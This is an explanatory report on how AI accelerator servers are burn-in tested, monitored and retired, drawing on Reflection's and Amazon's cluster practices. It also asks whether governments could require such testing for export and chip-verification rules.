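# Acceptance and periodic testing of AI accelerators, and whether governments could require it

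## What is tested on an AI accelerator, and why a government might care

Owners of AI accelerators use acceptance tests to find faulty hardware before it enters service, and periodic tests to find faults once it is in use. An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Companies with large clusters of these chips test them for their own benefit, because one faulty chip can stop or spoil work that runs on thousands. Governments have started to take an interest for different reasons. A US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), makes an independent laboratory test one of the conditions exporters must meet for a chance to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Whether a government could go further and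 require regular testing depends on what the tests can establish, which hardware they work on, how much they cost and how often they are wrong.

### Accelerators, servers and clusters

Operators mount accelerators in servers, also called nodes. Each server is one computer and often holds eight accelerators. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 GPUs that used servers with eight Nvidia B200s each. Some newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, come as whole racks. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that a problem in such a system can affect several connected trays of hardware together.

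A cluster is a large number of servers on one fast network. At Meta, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills several buildings, each divided into zones of many racks (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). A message between two buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, in many small steps. At each step, every accelerator calculates corrections from its own share of the work, and the next step can't start until the accelerators have exchanged results. If one fails, operators usually stop the whole job and restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the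 time, for training. The same failure rate works out to about one interruption per GPU every three and a half years, which would not be a problem for someone who owned a single GPU. Operators can also reduce the lost time without better testing. Meta's engineers raised the share of useful time to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups and restarting only the group with the fault.

If a job needs all of *n* units, and each gets through a day with probability *p* independently of the rest, the job gets through the day with probability *p*ⁿ. This is the multiplication rule in *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, call a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" at 10,000 GPUs. If they mean 0.01% per GPU per day, *p* is 0.9999 and the chance of a day without any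 failure is 37%, so a daily failure is likely but not guaranteed. At 100,000 GPUs, the chance of a day without any failure is about 1 in 22,000.

A unit that only slows down can do as much harm. Every step waits for all the accelerators to finish, so one slow unit delays the whole job. During the 504-GPU run, the operators repeatedly excluded servers whose training speed had dropped. Such faults may not produce an error code. *From Detection to Recovery* cites Wu and colleagues, who found slow units in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs in very large clusters; those jobs took 35% longer on average. It also cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs, mostly because the software had divided the work unevenly or paused to clear memory. A slow job is therefore weak evidence of a bad chip, and the operator has to test the hardware to find out whether a chip is at fault.

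### Three kinds of fault

In an engineering article on its own data centres, Meta sorts hardware faults into static, transient and silent errors.

A static error is always present, and a simple health check finds it. For example, an accelerator might not power on, or might not appear when the server lists its devices.

A transient error appears only under certain conditions, such as heavy load or high temperature. A GPU may work normally when idle, overheat and crash during a long job, and then pass a technician's check after it has cooled. To reproduce such faults, engineers can take the server out of production and recreate the conditions with artificial workloads.

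A silent error, or silent data corruption, is a wrong result with no error signal. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case to 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Investigating each fault of this kind took the team between several hours and several days.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, distinguish silent corruption from three milder results of a hardware fault: the output is unchanged, the chip detects and repairs the error, or the chip flags an error it cannot repair. They placed permanent faults in a simulated data-centre GPU and examined the wrong values it produced. Only about 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily spot. Half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Because one fault can corrupt many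 values, a check for impossible values would probably find more than 1% of faulty chips, but it is clearly a poor substitute for running a calculation with a known answer and checking the result.

### Failure over a unit's life

Most products fail in a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. According to NIST, the failure rate starts high and falls quickly over several weeks to a few months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and rises again as materials wear out. TWI's *Why do electronics devices fail?* attributes the early failures to manufacturing flaws. The standard way to catch them is burn-in, which means running hardware under heavy load for hours or days so that weak units fail before anyone depends on them.

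Burn-in works because stress brings failures forward. For heat, NIST gives the Arrhenius model, in which raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ (in kelvin) shortens the time to failure by a factor of

AF = exp[(ΔH / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and ΔH, the activation energy, depends on the physical process that causes the failure. Between 25 °C and 125 °C, the factor is 133 if ΔH is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0. An hour at 125 °C is therefore equivalent to five and a half days at 25 °C with the lower value and two years with the higher. Each failure process has its own factor, so a burn-in that exposes one kind of defect thoroughly may do little to expose another. Owners of finished servers run demanding computations instead of baking the machines at 125 °C, and the time saved is smaller and harder to calculate.

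Burn-in often finds simpler problems than a flaw in the chip. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that both of the project's clusters needed an initial period of testing and burn-in, which revealed badly seated cables and computers ordered wrongly in the communication software. *SIGMA* (2025) found that many training jobs on accelerators early in their product life failed within 5 to 20 minutes of starting, often before any computation had begun. This suggested that the servers were already faulty when the jobs were assigned to them, so the team began to validate each server before giving it work.

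The curve is only a rough guide, though. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* calls it a visual model and notes that makers rarely have enough data to fit one to a real product. Its shape may also not fit AI hardware. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) argue in *AIReSim* that modern hardware has become too complex and variable to test thoroughly at the start, so persistent faults, which should appear early or late in a device's life, now appear in the middle too. A small share of servers causes most of these failures, and nobody can identify those servers in advance. Meta also finds that a device may begin to fail computational checks only after months of use.

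There is little evidence about failures in old accelerators. Large AI data centres have existed for only a few years, as the blogger Sean Goedecke points out, and the evidence he collects is mostly companies' own statements, including Google's that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. A fixed retirement age for accelerators would therefore have little evidence to support it. The case for repeated testing rests on mid-life failures, which a single test at the start cannot catch.

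### Tests, thresholds and errors

New or repaired hardware must pass an acceptance test, which often includes burn-in, before it goes into service. A periodic test comes later, on a schedule or after a warning sign, and can be very small. For example, the scheduling software for the OLMo 2 clusters multiplied two arrays of numbers on the assigned GPUs before each job, and took the server out of use if the multiplication failed.

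Most tests produce a measurement, such as a speed, a temperature or a count, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a unit passes, fails or leaves service. Pattabiraman and colleagues model an operator who permanently removes a server once it has failed more than a set number of times within a given period. Any threshold produces some false positives, which are healthy units that fail the test and reduce the owner's capacity, and some false negatives, which are faulty units that pass, return to service and can bring down another job. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

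False positives matter most when faults are rare. Meta estimates that there is about one silent-error fault per thousand devices. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, 100 of them faulty, and a test that catches 90% of faulty units but wrongly fails 1% of healthy ones. The test will flag 90 faulty units and 999 healthy ones, so eleven of every twelve flagged units are healthy. An operator can handle this by retesting the flagged units. With the same test, a law requiring operators to scrap or return every unit that failed once would be a costly mistake.

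### Four things an official test could check

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The usual case for it, as given in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that computing power is detectable, because large training runs draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a state can deny access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and send abroad. A few companies also dominate supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names TSMC in chip manufacture, Nvidia in design and ASML in production equipment, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the accelerator chip. Control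 is weakest after the sale. Export controls assume that someone can tell where a chip has gone and who is using it, but Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide no means of doing so. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner.

An official test of an accelerator could serve four purposes, and a good test for one may be useless for another.

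An accelerator test could be a minimum-performance test, which checks that the chip works correctly and does at least what the maker promised. The owner and the tester both want to find faults, since an owner who hides one will have to deal with it later.

A government could check that the chip is no more powerful than the law allows, which requires a maximum-performance test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, for example, the laboratory confirms that processing power, memory and connection speeds are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. Read literally, that wording would let a broken chip pass. A measured speed also proves only that a chip can run at least that fast. To show that it cannot run faster, the laboratory has to know that no other firmware or power setting would increase its speed, and the exporter may have little reason to help find one.

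A government test could check that a chip is the one declared and is in the declared place. A speed test cannot show this, because a smuggled H200 runs as fast as a legal one. The Chip Security Act, a bill that came before the US Congress in 2025, addressed the problem partly by requiring licence holders to notify the government if they had credible information that a chip was in another location or with another user. A version before the House in June (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require exported chips to carry a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The bill is not yet law, but congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, 2026).

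Last, it could check that nobody has altered the chip. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act also covered tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the location check. Operators' own tests may be of little help here, because they mostly rely on readings from the hardware itself. Ansari considers the performance counters in current chips weak evidence when the owner is dishonest, because they are accessible to firmware and were designed for debugging.

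Operators test for the first of these purposes, and governments mostly want the other three. Amazon, Meta and the AI developer Reflection all test to learn whether their hardware works, so they have every reason to want an accurate answer. The H200 rule caps how powerful a chip can be, while the Chip Security Act and the inspection proposals concern a chip's identity, location and integrity. An owner may prefer that the government stay mistaken about those.

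## How new and repaired servers are admitted: Reflection's clusters

Before an accelerator runs its first job, the maker tests the chip at the factory, and the cloud provider or AI developer tests the finished server. Reflection, an AI company that publishes its models' weights, requires every new or repaired server to pass a test of at least two hours before it can join a cluster.

### Tests at the factory

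Makers stress chips with heat and voltage for both burn-in and qualification. In qualification, they test a sample of chips to find out whether the design and production process are good enough.

The conditions come from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body. Its *Temperature, Bias, and Operating Life* (2017) requires the inside of the chip to reach at least 125 °C, normally at the highest operating voltage on the data sheet. A maker can raise the voltage further to save time, but not to a level that could damage the chip. After the stress, the maker has a week to measure most kinds of chip. If it misses the deadline, it must stress them again, presumably because some of the damage fades once the power is off.

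How long a test runs depends on its purpose. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), which a 2025 edition has replaced, specifies 1,000 hours of testing on 77 chips from each of three production lots, with no failures. A shorter test of 48 to 168 hours estimates how many chips will fail in their first months. JEDEC uses the Arrhenius formula to convert the 1,000 hours into years of use at 55 °C. The result is nine years if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts but only 1.4 years if it is 0.4.

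Some chips could still fail the test even if every chip in the sample passes. If a share *q* of all chips would fail, the chance that 231 sample chips all pass is (1 − *q*)²³¹. That is 10% when *q* is 1%, and 50% when *q* is 0.3%. JEDEC therefore treats zero failures as showing, with 90% confidence, that no more than 1% of chips would fail. In a cluster of 10,500 accelerators, 1% is 105 chips. JEDEC also lets a maker cut the sample to a third for a single expensive product, and a data-centre accelerator could well qualify. Zero failures among 77 chips show, with the same confidence, only that no more than about 3% would fail.

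Chipmakers can't close this gap by running the 1,000-hour test on every chip, because JEDEC does not class the test as non-destructive. The test is also run on chips that haven't been soldered to a board, so it can't find a bad cable or a weak power supply in the finished server.

Burn-in is done on individual units, but the general standards hardly cover it. JEDEC's test method describes burn-in as a short form of the same stress and leaves its detailed use out of scope. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), an international standard based on the method's 2022 edition, also leaves it out. JEDEC does give burn-in guidelines for chips made to a US military specification, in *Selection of Burn-In/Life Test Conditions and Critical Parameters for QML Microcircuits* (2022). For commercial accelerators, the maker decides how long and at what temperature to burn in each chip, unless a customer's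 contract specifies this.

### Reflection's checks, repairs and strikes

Reflection trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on several clusters of GPUs. One stage of training used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the service the company built to find faulty servers, take them out of use and certify them before they return.

The process starts with passive checks, which run on every GPU server without disturbing the job in progress. If a server fails any of them, the service marks it as unhealthy in Kubernetes, the software that assigns work to servers, and the server gets no new jobs until it is repaired. A separate system then attempts the repair by rebooting the server, switching its power off and on, or handing it to the vendor, depending on the fault.

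Reflection also applies a two-strike policy to identify servers that fail repeatedly. It counts strikes separately for each health check, so a server with one network fault and one memory fault has one strike on each. This makes sense if a repeated symptom means that the first repair missed the cause. But it would be slower to identify a server that fails in a different way each time. Counting all failures together, as in the model by Pattabiraman and colleagues, would catch such a server. Reflection does not specify what happens after the second strike, or whether old strikes expire.

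Every server in a new cluster or returning from repair must then pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours, which puts the GPUs, the CPU and the connections under heavy load. For GB300 clusters, Reflection also tests whole racks. The passive checks are not enough alone because, as Nvidia's *Diagnostics* explains, a server with no recorded health problems can still fail under a test load.

Testing a server uses much less GPU time than an interruption wastes. During 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs, Reflection's job had to recover from 103 interruptions. The median time before training resumed was 9.7 minutes, a loss of about 990 GPU-hours. Testing an eight-GPU server for 2.5 hours uses 20 GPU-hours, so the test saves as much time as it uses if it prevents one interruption for every 50 servers tested. The actual threshold is lower, because the job typically needed another 34 minutes after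 a restart to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Repeating the test on every server once a month would use about 0.3% of a cluster's time, not counting the time needed to move work off the servers.

It is harder to tell how many interruptions the test prevents. Reflection raised the share of time spent on useful training from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the run, but it made several changes at once, including better detection of hardware faults, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint schedule. Some failures were also of kinds that no server test could find, such as power cuts across the whole fleet and login credentials that expired mid-run. Automatic marking sometimes missed bad servers, and staff had to mark them as unhealthy by hand.

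### What runs during an acceptance test

Reflection has not listed the individual tests, but Nvidia's standard diagnostic software, DCGM, gives a good idea of what they could be. *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of testing, each of which includes the tests below it. The times are upper limits for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

| Level | Time | What it adds |
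|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 seconds | Drivers, software libraries and pending memory repairs |
| 2 | 10.5 minutes | Memory, memory speed and the links to the GPUs |
| 3 | 35 minutes | Sustained arithmetic, sustained power and data exchange between GPUs |
| 4 | 2.25 hours | Long memory tests and rapid swings in power |

Nvidia suggests running the first level before a job starts, the second after a job fails, and the long suites before a server returns to service. The longest suite takes about as long as Reflection's acceptance test.

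The main arithmetic test makes each GPU multiply large matrices for several minutes at different levels of precision and, at the same time, writes values across the GPU's memory and reads them back. The software checks for wrong values, error codes, overheating and memory errors that the hardware cannot correct. Other tests require the GPU to hold a set computing speed or reach a set power draw, which is 350 watts in Nvidia's sample settings for one version of the H100.

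Some faults in the power supply appear only when demand changes. To find them, the cloud provider Crusoe raises and lowers the load on each GPU 20 times (Akesson and Volta, 2026, *Healthy by design*).

Memory tests write a known pattern and check that it comes back unchanged. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) mentions one pattern for AMD's accelerators, the "walking 1", in which a single 1 moves through a field of zeros. This exposes bits that are stuck or that disturb their neighbours.

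Link tests measure how fast data moves. A common one is the all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes numbers and receives the total, much as GPUs exchange their corrections after a training step. Nvidia's diagnostic software can run this test inside one server but, according to Yeruva, not across several, so operators need other tools to test the network.

For GB300 systems, Nvidia provides a longer procedure that covers whole racks. It starts with health checks on each server, then runs benchmarks across the rack, and ends with a long burn-in. The default time limit for a rack is four hours. Groups of racks must then pass network checks and long runs of arithmetic and data exchange, followed by a trial of a language model on dummy data. The person who starts the procedure can list servers to leave out. This lets an engineer skip a machine already known to be broken, but a government inspector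 would need to control the list.

### Failures without a bad chip, and bad chips that pass

Nvidia warns that a test can fail because of the cooling, the power supply, the software, the access permissions or another job running at the same time, rather than a bad chip. In *Working with GPUs*, the blogger vineethac (2026) describes several eight-GPU servers that began to fail the level 3 tests after a routine firmware update. Some of the GPUs had exceeded the user-set temperature limit of 87 degrees, but the investigation found no fault in the GPUs themselves.

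The temperature limit can also change between software versions. According to Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugin*, version 4.6 of the software checks temperature against the maximum that the GPU reports, and operators can no longer use the old setting to impose a lower limit. A GPU could therefore fail under an older version with a lower limit and pass under version 4.6 at the same temperature. A legal test would have to specify the software version as well as the threshold.

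When a link test between two AMD servers fails, either server could be at fault, so Crusoe's software tests the first server with a third one. If that test succeeds, the second server is probably faulty, and the first can stay in service.

Tests also miss faults. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page warns that Nvidia's diagnostics may not find errors that are unusual, appear only with certain workloads or take longer to show up. Akesson and Volta also accept that no test before service can prevent every later failure. When Crusoe finds a new kind of fault in production, its engineers write a test that would have caught it and add that test to the burn-in. Amazon has found that slow servers can pass burn-in and still delay a job, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on a single test at the start.

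### How AMD's framework sets a threshold

AMD's Cluster Validation Framework, which Yeruva describes, tests servers in stages and records each result as a label in Kubernetes. The first tests cover the GPUs, their memory and their links. A server that fails any of them gets the label "failed" and does not move on to the next stage. The operator can set the scheduler to send training jobs only to servers that have passed the final stage. After a repair, the operator clears the label and reruns the failed stage.

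The next stage measures how fast the GPUs in one server exchange data. The default threshold is 100 gigabytes per second, although a healthy server with eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators usually reaches 250 to 300. AMD left this margin because the chips have several modes, some of them slower. The default threshold is too low to catch one degraded link, although Yeruva writes that this stage does so. Yeruva says such a link can cut the speed by 15 to 30%, which would leave the server running at between 175 and 255 gigabytes per second.

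A higher threshold would help, but no single number separates good servers from bad ones. A server that normally reaches 300 and has lost 15% still runs at 255, which is faster than a healthy server at the bottom of the normal range. The operator would have to compare the server with its own earlier results to find that fault.

AMD's threshold for the network is much tighter. Each link between servers must carry 380 gigabits per second. The network cards are rated at 400, so a link fails if it runs more than 5% below the rated speed.

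Operators can change these numbers with a single command. The first hardware tests are optional and off by default. Yeruva suggests strict thresholds when a cluster first arrives, looser ones during burn-in, and production values for the final sign-off. Yeruva also recommends setting thresholds from the spread of results across the fleet. This makes sense for an operator who wants to find the weakest machines, but it would be an odd legal standard, because whether a server passed would depend on how good the rest of its fleet was.

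There is also no agreed length for an acceptance test. AMD's guide for customers lists single-server tests that would take about 34 hours if run one after another, and recommends trial training runs of 24 hours. It also includes ten hours of data-exchange tests across the full cluster. Reflection tests a server for at most 2.5 hours before admitting it, not counting its rack tests.

### Who sets the thresholds, and what enforces them

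The maker usually supplies the first set of thresholds. Nvidia ships default values for each product, but an operator can replace them with a settings file, or override both when starting the test. Some of the general defaults are very lenient. For example, the minimum speed for transfers between a GPU and its server defaults to zero.

Cloud providers often want more than the manufacturer's minimum. Nvidia's sample settings for the H100 accept a server connection of PCIe generation 3 or newer, while Crusoe treats any connection below its rated speed as a critical fault. A card rated for generation 5 that has dropped to generation 3 would pass under Nvidia's sample settings but fail at Crusoe.

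Crusoe runs up to 30 tests on each server, inside the same kind of virtual machine its customers will use. Servers that fail do not go to customers. After a repair, Crusoe runs either the full set again or only the tests related to the repair, whereas Reflection puts every repaired server through its acceptance test. Running only the related tests saves time, but it depends on a correct diagnosis.

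A customer's contract can set thresholds too. JEDEC defines a failed chip as one that does not meet the procurement document, so the buyer and seller decide what counts as a failure. The buyer of a whole cluster can agree on test results in advance and withhold sign-off until the supplier delivers them. People who rent accelerators usually see only a promise about the service. Crusoe promises that its GPU virtual machines will be available 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. That promise may be little help to a customer whose server is available but slow.

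Scheduling software does most of the day-to-day enforcement by withholding jobs from servers that fail checks. In Nvidia's system for GB300 racks, a server that fails a check at the start of a job stops receiving work, and the job goes back into the queue. The OLMo 2 clusters did much the same with their small multiplication test. But the operator controls the software. Nvidia's job-start checks are off by default, and an administrator can turn them on or off.

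A warranty gives the owner a claim against the maker, but Nvidia states that a separate process, not these diagnostic tests, determines whether a GPU qualifies for return.

No public authority sets a minimum standard for a working accelerator, runs these acceptance tests or checks the results. The US rule on H200-class exports requires a laboratory test, but it sets only maximum limits. Standards bodies do not enforce their standards either. IEC describes its publications as recommendations and does not certify compliance with them.

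A government that wanted to require acceptance tests could cite existing standards for qualifying chip designs. For finished servers, it would mostly find manuals that Nvidia and AMD wrote for their own products. Yeruva mentions a Microsoft framework that standardises compliance tests across vendors, but the framework concentrates on the interfaces for managing servers and does not test how well the servers handle real work.

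## When a slow server is withdrawn: Amazon's Guard system

A grey node is a server that passes standard health checks but runs slower than its peers under real work. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon built to find grey nodes during training, retest them and remove those that do not recover. The paper gives the system's thresholds and error rates, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of a law that banned servers after a single failure on a similar test.

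### How a server can be slow without failing

Heat is a common cause of slowness. When a GPU gets too hot, it lowers its clock frequency, the number of cycles it runs per second. Liu and colleagues compared four GPUs. Those at 50 °C and 60 °C ran at 1.93 GHz, one at 69 °C ran at 1.78 GHz, and one at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz, about 28% slower than the coolest. A GPU slowed by heat can keep working without reporting an error. The GPU at 77 °C would also pass a temperature test with a limit of 87 °C, like the test on the servers that vineethac investigated. But in a training job, the other GPUs have to wait for the slow one.

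Other faults stay hidden because the system works around them. In Amazon's servers, each GPU has its own network adapter. When the adapter for GPU 7 failed in one server, Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, sent the traffic through GPU 0's adapter instead. This doubled the traffic on GPU 0's adapter but triggered no hardware alert. Repairing a fault of this kind shortened each training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. Failed adapters were harder to overlook at Reflection. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how a bug in NCCL kept them from raising an error, so the job hung until a timer stopped it.

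*MCCL* (2026) traces slow network parts to recovery mechanisms that keep a damaged part running at lower performance. Memory repairs can hide damage in a similar way, because the hardware replaces failing rows of high-bandwidth memory with spare ones. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, found slower workloads on 5.6% of servers with one to ten of these repairs and on 83.3% of servers with more than ten, although very few servers had that many. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, one GPU in the 504-GPU cluster accumulated 254 repaired rows over 55 days without an error code. The server then stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators had to replace it. Nvidia advises operators that they can ignore errors that the hardware corrects.

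Burn-in misses many of these faults because it is short and mostly checks that the hardware works. Communication tests often last only a few seconds, and NCCL can route traffic around a bad link during the test. Some faults appear only under a particular mix of work. Xiong and colleagues found virtual machines with Nvidia A100 GPUs that slowed down only when they calculated and communicated at the same time. Separate tests of calculation and communication gave normal results.

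A grey node may also contain good accelerators. Liu and colleagues found that better settings for the CPUs, the servers' general-purpose processors, could raise training speed by up to 15% with the same GPUs. Xiong and colleagues note that GPUs in warmer parts of a rack may slow down because they get too little cool air. Moving such a GPU to a cooler place might restore its speed.

### How Guard finds a slow server

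Guard collects readings from each server every 30 to 60 seconds. They include each GPU's temperature, clock frequency, power use and workload, as well as network errors and transmission speed. Guard then compares each server with the others running the same job, instead of applying fixed limits.

Guard's main signal is the time each training step takes, because a slow server affects the user by making steps longer. All the servers finish each step together, so Guard needs hardware readings to identify which one caused a delay. It flags a server only if several readings differ from those of its peers over consecutive periods, which avoids reacting to every brief change in temperature or network traffic. An error count alone is not enough to classify a server as faulty.

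Fixed limits work badly because healthy GPUs differ. For *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues ran identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. Run times varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs, depending on the hardware and the setting, and by 1% to 6.5% between repeated runs on a single GPU. With a spread of 14%, a rule that rejected every GPU more than 10% slower than the fastest would reject some healthy ones.

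If the cooling fails in a whole building and all the servers slow down together, comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem. An operator would have to compare the job's current speed with its earlier speed to notice.

### When Guard replaces a server

Guard's response depends on how much the server slows the job.

| Effect on training | Response |
|---|---|
| No visible slowdown | Keep the server in the job and watch it more closely |
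| A sustained slowdown of about 10% | Wait until the next checkpoint before acting |
| A slowdown of 20% or more, or a stall | Restart the job at once with a healthy server |

The conference slides by Liu and colleagues extend the first response, closer monitoring, to any slowdown below 10%. Under that rule, the failed network adapter, which made each step about 4% longer, would get only that response. Neither version gives a response for slowdowns between 10% and 20%, but waiting for the next checkpoint seems natural.

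Waiting for the next checkpoint before restarting can save a lot of work. On the 504-GPU cluster, checkpoints were about 2.2 hours apart for most of the training. If a server becomes 10% slower halfway between two checkpoints, waiting for the next one loses about 7 minutes to slower training, whereas restarting at once discards 67 minutes of work. Either way, loading the checkpoint and data takes about another half hour.

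At a 20% slowdown, waiting would lose 13 minutes, still much less than 67. An immediate restart therefore makes sense mainly if the server is likely to get worse or stall, or if checkpoints are so frequent that a restart loses little work. The right threshold for replacing a slow server depends on how the operator runs the job as well as on the state of the hardware, so a single legal threshold would suit some clusters badly.

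### Retest, repair and removal

A flagged server must pass a retest, which Amazon calls a node sweep, before it can return to the pool of healthy servers. The sweep first measures how fast each GPU calculates under sustained load and how fast pairs of GPUs in the server exchange data. It then tests communication between servers. Amazon tried groups of two, four and eight servers and found that two were enough to reveal most communication faults. In practice, one to two hours is long enough to find a persistent slowdown.

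Servers that pass both parts go back to work, and those that fail stay in quarantine. If a server reports GPU or network errors, Amazon first reboots it and reinstalls its drivers. If the errors continue, Amazon sets up the server's software from scratch. It replaces the server only if these repairs fail. A server that recovers must pass another sweep before it returns.

Amazon has a separate rule that if a server enters this process three times within a week, a staff member marks it for termination, meaning removal and replacement, without completing the other steps. Liu and colleagues chose this number from experience and accept that other clusters may need a different one. Reflection also treats repetition as a warning in its two-strike policy.

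Good evidence supports counting repeated failures. On the 504-GPU cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) concludes that repeated failures on one server are a better warning than the severity of any single failure. The length of the counting window also matters. One server in that study lost contact with a GPU three times over ten months, and a rule that counts only failures within the same week would miss this pattern.

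Slow servers and GPUs may still be useful, and a ban on them would rule out two ways of using them. The operators of the 504-GPU cluster kept suspect servers out of the main training run by giving them jobs that needed only one server. Golden and colleagues suggest leaving a slow GPU in a large job but giving it the part of the work where it delays the others least. In their test with a GPU slowed to 1,200 MHz, the best position added up to 11.5 percentage points less delay than the worst.

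### What changed after Amazon introduced Guard

Liu and colleagues compared four combinations of tests on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. They measured the mean time to failure and the share of the GPUs' peak computing speed that training used.

| Tests in use | Mean time to failure | Share of peak speed used |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in and communication tests only | 6.6 hours | 5% |
| With node sweeps added | 8.1 hours | 10% |
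| With monitoring during training added | 9.2 hours | 14% |
| With an enhanced node sweep | 16.7 hours | 17% |

With the full system, the mean time to failure was two and a half times as long as with burn-in and communication tests alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues report that the average training step fell from 17 to 10 seconds and the variation between runs from 20% to 1%. These improvements support the claim that burn-in alone leaves many slow servers in service.

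The contribution of each part of Guard is less clear, because Amazon added the parts in sequence and did not report a result for monitoring without node sweeps. Monitoring added 1.1 hours to the mean time to failure when sweeps were already in use, but it might have added more or less without them. The enhanced sweep accounts for 7.5 of the 10.1 hours gained, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how it differs from the ordinary sweep.

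Liu and colleagues collected these results over several months of training, and they also do not report a comparison cluster that ran without Guard during that time. Better CPU settings, software updates or the early removal of a few very bad servers could have produced some of the gain. A government could not use these figures to predict what compulsory retesting would achieve in another company's cluster.

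### What one failed test shows

Liu and colleagues report that Guard wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples, a false-positive rate of 12.4%, and missed 78 of 1,000 faulty ones, a false-negative rate of 7.8%.

If faults are rare, most of the flagged servers may still be healthy, as in the earlier example with 100,000 accelerators. Suppose 20 of 1,000 servers, or 2%, are faulty (this rate is not from Amazon). One test would flag about 18 of the 20 faulty servers and about 122 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 13% of the flagged servers would be faulty.

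The result depends heavily on the starting share of defective servers. Xiong and colleagues report that Microsoft's tests identified 10.36% of servers as defective, though some of these may be false positives. The table applies Guard's error rates to the assumed 2%, to Microsoft's 10.36% and to the equal split in Amazon's samples.

| Share of servers that are faulty | Faulty servers flagged, per 1,000 tested | Healthy servers flagged, per 1,000 tested | Share of flagged servers that are faulty |
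|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 122 | 13% |
| 10.36% | 96 | 111 | 46% |
| 50% | 461 | 62 | 88% |

In the 2% case, a law that banned every server after one failed test would remove about 140 servers, 18 of them faulty. At eight GPUs per server, the owner would lose 976 GPUs in healthy servers, and about two faulty servers would stay in use. A small cluster might have to stop work altogether. The 504-GPU cluster had 63 servers and needed 60 at once for its main job. A false-positive rate of 12.4% would remove about eight healthy servers, leaving too few to start that job.

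Amazon can tolerate these errors because its first steps are easy to reverse. A healthy server that Guard flags by mistake usually returns to service after an hour or two of retesting. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) advises operators to be more cautious and wait for repeated faults before even quarantining a GPU.

Repeated tests would help a great deal if their errors were independent. In the 2% case, about 17 faulty and 15 healthy servers would fail two tests in a row. About 16 faulty and 2 healthy servers would fail three in a row, so 89% of the servers facing removal would be faulty. However, about four of the 20 faulty servers would pass at least one of the three tests and escape removal.

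In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some GPUs were consistently slower than others at the same work, while each GPU's speed changed little over time. A healthy GPU could therefore fail every time because it is naturally slow or sits in a warm part of a rack. A fair retest should change the conditions, for example by moving the server to a cooler place or comparing it with different servers.

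The error rates are uncertain because Liu and colleagues do not explain how they decided which samples were truly healthy and which were faulty. If they relied on the node sweep, the rates measure only how often Guard's first signal agreed with its second. Xiong and colleagues argue that there is no independent way to establish which parts are defective, because hardware specifications do not reliably predict how fast real work will run.

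It is also unclear whether one sample means one server or one server over a certain period. The difference matters for a test that runs continuously. An operator could tolerate wrongly flagging 12.4% of healthy servers once a month, but if that happened every few minutes, most of the cluster would soon be in quarantine.

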